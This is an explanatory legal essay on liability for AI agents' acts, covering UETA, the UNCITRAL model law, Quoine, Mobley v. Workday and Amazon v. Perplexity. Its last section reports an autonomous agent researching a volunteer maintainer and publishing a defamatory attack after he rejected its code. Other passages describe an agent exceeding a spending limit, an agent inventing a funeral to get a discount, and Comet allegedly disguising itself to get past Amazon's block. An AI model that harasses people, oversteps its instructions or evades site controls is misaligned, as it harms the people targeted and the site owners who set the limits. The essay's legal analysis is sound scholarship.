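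On this approach, Owen's limit counts, so the agent had no actual authority to spend $740 and the airline has to rely on apparent authority. Owen gave the agent his card and login, which is roughly what Martin did for his associate. But apparent authority protects people who believe they are dealing with someone's representative, and the airline's system probably took the agent for Owen himself. Most courts would probably still hold him to the purchase, since he made that impression possible.

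The two approaches therefore agree about the basic case, but they come apart when the facts change:

| What happens | Software as a tool | Agency rules by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The airline sees an ordinary $740 booking | The purchase binds Owen | The purchase probably binds Owen through apparent authority |
| The booking request also shows his $500 limit | Owen can probably cancel for mistake | The purchase doesn't bind Owen, because the airline knew the limit |
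| Owen learns the price and takes the flight | The purchase already bound him | He ratifies it and owes $740 |
| The agent invents a funeral to get a discount | Owen pays damages if he knew or was careless | Owen may pay damages as an employer would, even if blameless |

The agency analogy is more favorable to Owen on the price than on the invented funeral. A court that applies the rules on authority to an AI agent will find it hard to explain why it leaves out employer's liability, since both belong to the same body of law and both assume that the worker is a person.

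Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a real example of the visible limit in the table. The user signs a "mandate" that can include a price limit and is sent with the purchase. A seller that receives a mandate with a limit and charges more can hardly claim to have been misled.

Neither approach lets Owen blame the software itself. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. PYMNTS notes that the law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers people like Owen as well as companies.

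### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute from 1999, was written with automated purchases in mind. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but such a program is not a legal agent. Under the official comments, it is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

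Section 14, whose enacted text appears in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. It also lets an electronic agent and a person form one. The airline's booking system is an electronic agent too, so Owen can't escape the contract merely because software acted on both sides. The comments answer the objection that nobody intended the contract by saying that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

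Under Section 14, a contract *may* arise in this way, but other law determines its terms. A separate section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was the act of that person or their electronic agent. The comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set limits. Owen's agent exceeded its limit, which the drafters assumed couldn't happen because they pictured a program that acts only within its preset programming. Owen's $500 limit was a phrase in a request, which a model can fail to follow, rather than a setting that blocks larger payments.

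The drafters wrote that programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions, citing a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on whether computers can make contracts. They said courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to account for these abilities, but did not suggest what the new interpretation should be.

Owen might expect help from Section 10, which covers errors. Its rule for individuals is generous, as the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* shows. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it.

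This protects Owen if he types the wrong date himself, but not if his agent does, because the comments confine the rule to errors that individuals make. Airline websites normally show a page for checking the details before payment. The comments recommend such pages so that customers can catch their mistakes, but an AI agent can click through one without Owen seeing it.

Another part of section 10 fits Owen's case better. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes and errors, and one of them skips it, the party who followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. In the comments' example of a change, a buyer orders 100 widgets and his own system turns the order into 1,000, which is close to what happened to Owen. But he and the airline hadn't agreed on any such procedure. If both had agreed to check every purchase against a signed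 mandate and the airline hadn't done so, he would have a good argument.

Otherwise, under section 10, the ordinary law of mistake applies to Owen. The Act establishes that software can make a contract, but it adds almost nothing to existing law on whether a contract binds someone whose software did not follow instructions.

### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the problem, explicitly considering AI, and adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but UNCITRAL's texts have shaped electronic commerce law in many countries, and the American Act drew on one of them.

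Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone does not change this. According to the guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not know about each step the system takes.

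Owen gave the agent its task and gets the seat, so the purchase is his, even though the company that supplies the agent controls most of its settings. UNCITRAL wrote the rule for people who use systems run by others and have little control over them, which fits Owen better than the preset program the American drafters assumed. The guide also says that article 7 doesn't settle liability, displace agency law or affect any claim Owen has against the supplier.

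Article 8 deals with surprises. It is optional, because some of those who prepared the law thought that ordinary contract law was enough. The starting point is that people who use an automated system in trade bear the risk of what it produces. A party can't rely on the other side's automated action, however, if two conditions hold:

- the person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it;
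- the party relying on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

Owen might meet the first condition because he had set a limit, although a supplier's warning that the agent makes mistakes would weaken his case. He fails the second because the airline had no reason to think anything was wrong with a $740 fare. The outcome would be different if the agent had bought 74 seats on the same flight, all in his name. Any airline employee would notice the problem, and article 8 doesn't let the airline benefit from having no employee check the order. The parties can agree to exclude the article, so a seller's terms could remove this protection.

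Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting more such terms for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The 28 May version of their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is a working draft that the institute has not approved. The terms are for contracts between businesses, so they would not help Owen.

### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v. B2C2

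Both the law of mistake and article 8 depend on what the other side knew or should have known. When programs trade with each other, there may be no person who knew about the trade when it happened. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided in February 2020.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. The program used data from the exchange to set its prices, and Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when there was too little data. In April 2017 an error by Quoine cut the flow of orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then automatically closed out the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.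 Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law a contract can fail if one party actually knows that the other is mistaken about a term. Courts can sometimes set a contract aside if that party behaved unconscionably and ought to have known of the mistake. No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

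The majority looked to the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected what Boonen had decided when he wrote it. The judges asked whether, at any point from then until the trades took place, he realised that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to exploit such a mistake. They found that he didn't. They also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the contract. B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one.

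Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning of the trades. Any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance objected to letting B2C2 keep a windfall just because no human had been watching.

The majority's approach worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had written down the number 10. It works badly for an AI agent mainly because nobody has chosen the $740 ticket. That remains true even if the developer makes the language model close to deterministic by setting it always to pick the most likely next fragment.

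Suppose the airline makes the mistake instead, listing Owen's $740 flight at $7.40, and the agent buys it within a second. The developer's engineers had never heard of the flight, the supplier wrote only general instructions about shopping, and Owen innocently asked for a fare under $500. If a court looks only at what these people knew, it will always find that nobody knew about the error, and the airline will lose however absurd the price. The majority's test still works against someone who tells an agent to hunt for pricing errors, because that person, like a programmer with a dishonest plan, has decided in advance to exploit mistakes.

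Mance's test holds up better because it doesn't depend on a programmer. A court applying it considers what a reasonable person would have seen in the transaction, which is nearly the same as the second condition in article 8. The trial judge in *Quoine*, Simon Thorley, expected the law on computers' knowledge to develop, especially for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but left the matter to judges.

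An AI agent can also leave evidence that Boonen's program could not. Many models write working notes before they act, and those notes might include a remark that $7.40 is probably an error. Agency law normally treats a legal principal as knowing the relevant facts that the legal agent knows, so a court reasoning by analogy could treat Owen as having known about the likely error. If the AI is treated as a tool, the remark is only text that Owen never read. The analogy gives the more sensible result here, because Owen shouldn't benefit from not looking. But the notes are uncertain evidence of why a model acted, so a court would do better to rely on the price itself.

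### A company as legal agent: Mobley v. Workday

A program can't be a legal agent, but the company that supplies it can. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a hiring discrimination claim proceed on that theory. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used the software, and says that all of them rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023.

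According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, his lawyers argued that anti-discrimination law should cover Workday as an employment agency, a legal agent of the employers or an indirect employer. The legal agent argument succeeded because of the statutes' wording. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, for example, defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held that an employer can't escape the law by delegating hiring to someone else, and that the company it delegates to can itself be liable.

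Workday replied that it only supplied a tool. Lin's test was whether the software takes part in the decision. A spreadsheet maker doesn't become an employer's legal agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject the older ones. By Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating to software from delegating to people. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which means practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever the intention.

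Lin's theory makes Workday the legal agent, and Workday is a company that can consent, pay and go to court. The case therefore does not change the Restatement's comment about computer programs. PYMNTS instead describes Workday's screening tool as the agent under this theory, and Chang's essay ends by saying that the algorithm always was the agent.

The weak point is control, because a legal principal has to be able to direct the legal agent, and employers can't inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that employers keep enough control because they can end the contract, switch features off, audit results and overrule individual decisions. Being able to end the contract is very weak evidence of control, since any customer can stop using a supplier. Being able to switch features off and overrule rejections is better evidence, because under the Restatement a legal principal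 can give further instructions once the work has begun.

Chang also argues that three independent sources now support the theory: Lin's order, the plaintiffs' latest complaint and a California regulation of October 2025. These sources are not very independent, because California finalised the regulation after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers were restating a theory on which they had already won a ruling. The regulation still matters because it defines an employer's agent to include anyone who acts on its behalf "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system.

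No court has yet found that Workday was anyone's legal agent or that its software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants join, though the bar at this stage was low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held. In June a judge kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

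On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that any agency relationship would have to be judged job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates would show much more. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

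Employers also remain exposed to liability. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Lin's reasoning suggests another answer to Owen's problem. Owen delegated the choice of a ticket to a service that a company runs, and he could have stopped it or given it new instructions. If that company were his legal agent, it would have a duty to stay under $500 and would have to compensate him for his loss, as a human assistant would. Under the Restatement, agency depends on the facts of the relationship rather than the label the parties give it, so a contract clause denying agency wouldn't settle the question, although the supplier's terms may limit what Owen can recover.

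Owen's claim would face serious obstacles. Lin was interpreting statutes that mention agents, while Owen's claim would rest on general law. The company may have agreed only to provide software, not to act for him. Chang would also exclude anyone who merely publishes a model, so if Owen ran a freely downloadable agent on his own computer, no company would fill the role.

### The four questions applied

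The model chose the flight and filled in the form, and Owen's agent sent the booking. Nearly all the words of the contract came from the airline's website. Owen wrote the only sentence that set a limit, but the airline never saw it.

To the airline, the booking expressed Owen's position because it came through his account, with his name and card. He is therefore the principal of an offer to pay a price he had ruled out. He also has to answer for it by paying, whether a court treats the agent as his tool, reasons by analogy, or applies the Act or the model law. The hypothesis holds here, and for a reason closer to its own logic than carelessness, which decided Moffatt's claim. Apparent authority and article 8 both depend on what the other side could reasonably take to be Owen's position. If the airline can see his limit, or sells him 74 seats, it can't reasonably think he agreed, and he has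 a good chance of escaping the contract.

The same test applies to Helen's email to her landlord. Mr Hobbs could reasonably read the offer to share the cost as hers. Her better argument is that "I'd be happy to share the cost if that helps" names no amount and sounds more like the start of a negotiation than a firm offer.

In Mobley's case against Workday, by contrast, each rejection meant that a particular employer didn't want him. The employers were therefore the principals, but he sued none of them. If Workday has to pay, it will be for taking part in those decisions, although no applicant would have taken a rejection as Workday's opinion.

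## An agent on someone else's site: Amazon v. Perplexity

The airline that sold Owen his ticket didn't mind what was using his account, but Amazon objected to Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that shops for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity carried on, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under American anti-hacking law. Nobody disputed that the customers wanted the assistant there. The judges had to decide who counts as entering a website when an agent does so at a customer's request but against the owner's wishes.

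### From a request to a click

Comet works much like Google Chrome and runs on the user's own computer. The assistant is optional. Suppose Owen asks it to reorder his printer ink. Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets out the mechanism in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026):

1. Owen's browser, which is logged in to his Amazon account, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
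2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from Owen's laptop to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to open his past orders.
4. The browser carries out the instruction, which sends a new request from Owen's laptop to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the assistant finishes the task. Perplexity's servers direct every step, but Amazon's servers receive requests only from Owen's laptop. Smith took his clearest description of this from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which a digital-rights group and its allies filed in support of Perplexity. He noted that the two companies described the system the same way.

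Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a short piece of text that identifies the software, with each request. Comet's string did not reveal that an AI agent was in use. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome. Perplexity presumably didn't send a string that identified the assistant because Amazon could have used it to recognise and block the assistant.

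### Access without authorization

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the 1980s to punish hacking. It first protected government and financial computers, but since 1996 it has covered any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which includes practically every computer on the internet. It is mainly a criminal law, though victims can also sue. A company in Amazon's position has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

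A thief who logs in with a stolen password plainly breaks this law. Cases in which the defendant had some kind of permission are harder, and courts have tended to read the law narrowly in them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying data from public web pages is not access without authorization, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

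Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a person's contacts from several social networks. Its users shared their Facebook logins with it, and during a promotion it caused messages to go out to their friends through Facebook. It continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. He needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building. The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its permission.

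### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, applied the *Power Ventures* reasoning. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The loss that the claim required came largely from the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

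Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this framework to AI agents. Chesney had indicated that the question was close. Her preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial, required Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts and, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*, to delete the data it had collected. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold before its 17 March start date.

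### What each side said about entering

On appeal, Perplexity argued mainly that it had not accessed Amazon's computers. Under *Van Buren*, accessing a computer means entering it, and Perplexity said none of its computers had entered Amazon's. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the company's comparison with Apple, which doesn't access Amazon when somebody shops there using Apple's Safari browser. Perplexity also argued that the assistant had no intentions beyond the user's instructions. Even if Perplexity had accessed Amazon, it argued, the account holders had authorized it.

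Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the assistant acts on them. Perplexity had written that the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers determine what it does, so those decisions should count as Perplexity's. This is a good argument because Owen asked for ink but didn't choose which buttons to press or which pages to open. Perplexity also advertised the assistant's independence, which weakens any claim that it is a passive display.

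At the June hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as one where "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. That is almost exactly the safe deposit box analogy from *Power Ventures*, and it would have favoured Amazon. Tung added that much depended on finding the proper analogy. Another judge, John Hinderaker, wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent.

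### A tool and two people who might be using it

On 4 August the three judges set the injunction aside. Smith reasoned in the opinion that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. However advanced the assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon. Smith then concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was using the tool to gain entry. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.

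Calling the assistant a tool means it isn't the intruder, though neither side had claimed it was, and leaves open whether Owen or Perplexity was using it. The definition of "whoever" that Smith cites, from federal firearms law, includes companies, so the word fits Perplexity as well as it fits Owen. Contract law leaves the same question open when it treats software as its user's tool, but the supplier is seldom a plausible answer there, because when software books a flight to Denver, for example, it is clearly the user who wants the flight.

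The court gives little argument for treating Owen, rather than Perplexity, as the person using the tool. It stresses that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, but it doesn't treat that as conclusive, since it goes on to consider whether Perplexity gains access through the assistant. Indirect communication could hardly be conclusive, because a criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop with malware and uses it to break into a bank has accessed the bank's computers, even though every request came from the laptop. Comet differs in that the laptop's owner asked for the task.

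But the users in *Power Ventures* had asked too. Smith writes that the cases differ "in several respects" but gives only one. He says the earlier judges assumed, without discussing the question, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook. That explains why he didn't feel bound by their assumption, but it isn't a difference between what the two companies did. He could have pointed instead to whose machine sent the requests, which is the most important remaining difference if the customers' consent is the same in both cases. Power Ventures contacted Facebook from its own computers, and when Facebook blocked its internet address, it switched to others.

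Smith also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a lower court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users. He accepted that Comet's assistant does more than collect data, so neither precedent matched.

The last part of his reasoning is the most convincing. Because the CFAA is a criminal law, courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. Amazon's reading would have extended an anti-hacking law to conduct far removed from hacking. It could also have made Owen a criminal accomplice for helping Perplexity to enter Amazon, which Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a related worry that Amazon's reading would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools in the public interest.

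### Moving the browser to Perplexity's servers

Changing only the machine that runs the browser shows how much the ruling depends on it. Suppose Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre and showed Owen a picture of the screen, as OpenAI did with its early agent Operator.

| | Browser on Owen's laptop | Browser on Perplexity's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the ink | Owen | Owen |
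| What picks each click | Perplexity's AI | Perplexity's AI |
| Whose order Amazon receives | Owen's | Owen's |
| Whose machine contacts Amazon | Owen's | Perplexity's |
| Who "accesses" Amazon under the CFAA | Owen, according to the Ninth Circuit | Possibly Perplexity, as in *Power Ventures* |

In Goffman's terms, Owen is the principal of the order in both columns, and the model is the author of the clicks. Only the animator changes, because Owen's own browser delivers the requests on the laptop and Perplexity's does in the data centre. If that change alters the outcome, Owen's being the principal didn't decide it, and the August ruling doesn't support the hypothesis that the principal answers, even though it attributes the act to Owen.

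The outcome in the right-hand column is uncertain. Ropes & Gray says only that a design in which the company's servers contact the site directly "may yield a different result". Eric Goldman, commenting on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. A judge who followed that reasoning could find that Owen accesses Amazon wherever the browser runs. The rule of lenity would also still help Perplexity.

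Goldman also discusses a case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. The facts are murky, but Goldman reads them as showing that the brokers ran the software themselves. However, RMG relayed the brokers' purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what suppliers of agents do for their users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the supplier will count as the one acting.

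Miller (2026) points out in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that AI companies have a strong incentive to build agents that work through their users' browsers and devices. It is somewhat odd that, under such a rule, Perplexity could lose by moving a program from one computer to another when Owen receives the same ink either way. But the distinction isn't wholly arbitrary, because a company that runs thousands of logged-in browsers on its own servers is a far better target for thieves than any one customer's laptop. A site's owner has good reason to care about that security risk, though it has little to do with who wanted the ink.

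### An agent that doesn't identify itself

The strongest part of Amazon's case concerns whether Perplexity had authorization, which the Ninth Circuit did not decide. Smith found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon at all, so he didn't need to address authorization. He did not rule that Perplexity was entitled to disguise its agent.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it set up a technical barrier against Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity's representative Shevelenko had falsely denied that Comet was "agentic", contradicting the company's own marketing. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon's block.

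If Amazon can prove this, it has a good answer to one of the main criticisms of the March order. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argued that failing to identify an agent at most breaks Amazon's conditions of use, and that after *Van Buren* breaking a contract isn't hacking. That is right when the only barrier is a written rule, but deliberately evading a block that Amazon built is much closer to hacking.

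Amazon argues more broadly that it can't decide whether to admit agents if they look like people. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her and gives one of Amazon's reasons for objecting to agents, that they bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

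Amazon knew who the customer was, because the order came from Owen's account and Owen would pay for it. The disguise hid the fact that software was choosing the clicks. That hardly matters to the sale, but it matters a good deal to a shop that arranges its pages to influence people. Amazon's objection is partly commercial self-interest, since it launched its own shopping agents in 2025. But a shopkeeper may turn away personal shoppers for selfish reasons, and a personal shopper who wanted to respect that decision would have to disclose their role.

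Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. It said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges doubted that customers would blame Amazon for the failings of an assistant they had chosen. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity pointed out that the assistant had been available for eight months before the March order without any evidence of damage to Amazon's reputation.

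### Back in the lower court

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The decision covers only what "access" means in the CFAA and a similar California law, on the facts in the filings. He left open whether Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that amounts to access, and whether it could be liable for the assistant's actions under other law, including tort law. Because the ruling was on an interim order, it decided only that Amazon would probably lose on these claims.

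Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August, according to FindLaw. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports Amazon's argument that the judges had used the wrong standard of review and that their ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with little other case law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September.

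The case then returned to San Francisco, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Smith's conclusion rests on the companies' account of how Comet worked, so if part of that account was wrong, Chesney could reach a different result without disagreeing with him about the law.

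Suing for breach of contract has worked before for a company that lost on the CFAA. Ropes & Gray notes that after the Ninth Circuit's decision in *hiQ*, the lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

### The users' position

Under Amazon's theory, Perplexity was the intruder and Owen was at most its accomplice. The decision protected users from being treated as accomplices but increased their risk of being directly liable. Under the court's reading, Owen is the person who accesses Amazon, so he breaks the law if that access is ever unauthorized. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring such claims against Perplexity's users.

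For most people the criminal risk looks small. Owen has an account and is allowed to use it, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat a breach of Amazon's conditions as a computer crime. The risk would be greater if Amazon wrote to Owen personally to withdraw his permission to use the site and he then sent the assistant back in. The reasoning in *Power Ventures* would then apply to him directly, without any need to treat him as an accomplice.

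Breach of contract is the more realistic legal risk. A footnote in Smith's opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users, and IAPP observes that the clauses on agents cover people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". That describes Owen better than Perplexity, which may never have agreed to the clauses.

Amazon is unlikely to sue customers over printer ink, since it would recover almost nothing and lose their business, and blocking their AI agents is cheaper. In September, people who sent Muse, Meta's AI assistant, to shop at Amazon began to see a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse, and Muse's users could no longer shop there with it.

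## An attack nobody ordered: the matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. The agent had its own accounts, and nothing on the page showed whose agent it was, whereas Amazon could always see which customer had sent Comet into its store.

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project was receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that it had begun to require a human who could explain each change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is the first of his four posts about the episode.

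### From rejected code to a public attack

The agent submitted its code through GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. The change replaced one operation with a faster one, and the agent reported a 36 per cent cut in running time. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had set the task aside for human beginners. In his second post, he explains that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up as an exercise than he would have needed to make it. The maintainers later decided that the gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

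Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on the agent's blog, lists what the agent did next. Under the note "Research the target", the agent searched Shambaugh's GitHub record and found that he had contributed at least seven speed improvements of his own. It wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on GitHub's web hosting service and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The link was wrong, so the agent deleted the comment and posted another.

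In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because it threatened him and he wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than his. The agent later published a conciliatory post, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, and called its response "personal and unfair", but the attack stayed online.

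### The operator's statement

About a week after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward in an anonymous statement. The Shamblog reprints much of it in its fourth post. Shambaugh calls this person the operator, but in the terms used for Helen and Owen, they are the user.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work for days on somebody's computer. The operator had put it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept their own data safe. Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders, reply to comments on GitHub, and write frequent blog posts that they could read instead of receiving messages.

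The operator describes their part as replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, although the statement as printed includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which must be missing a "not". When the agent reported that people were objecting to the post, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The operator's statement doesn't explain why the agent then kept running until six days after the attack.

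The operator also switched between models from several companies. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents this as a way to stop any one company from seeing everything the agent did, but Shambaugh's wording could mean only that it had this effect. Deliberately avoiding the companies' monitoring would count much more heavily against the operator than trying different models.

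The operator published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which the software loads at the start of each session. It described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, "push back when necessary" and champion free speech. Its only prohibitions were "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information. Everything else was "fair game", and nothing in the file forbade posts about named people. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The file also resembles the vaguer warnings that worked less well in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

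OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to rewrite it. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared or changed, and suspected that the agent had picked up ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Who was behind the post

Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
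| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval | 75% | The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It researched and wrote faster than a person could, then apologised and attacked nobody else. |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have invented the statement. They could message the agent throughout, and no private logs are available. |
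| A human posed as an AI agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before. One study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. |

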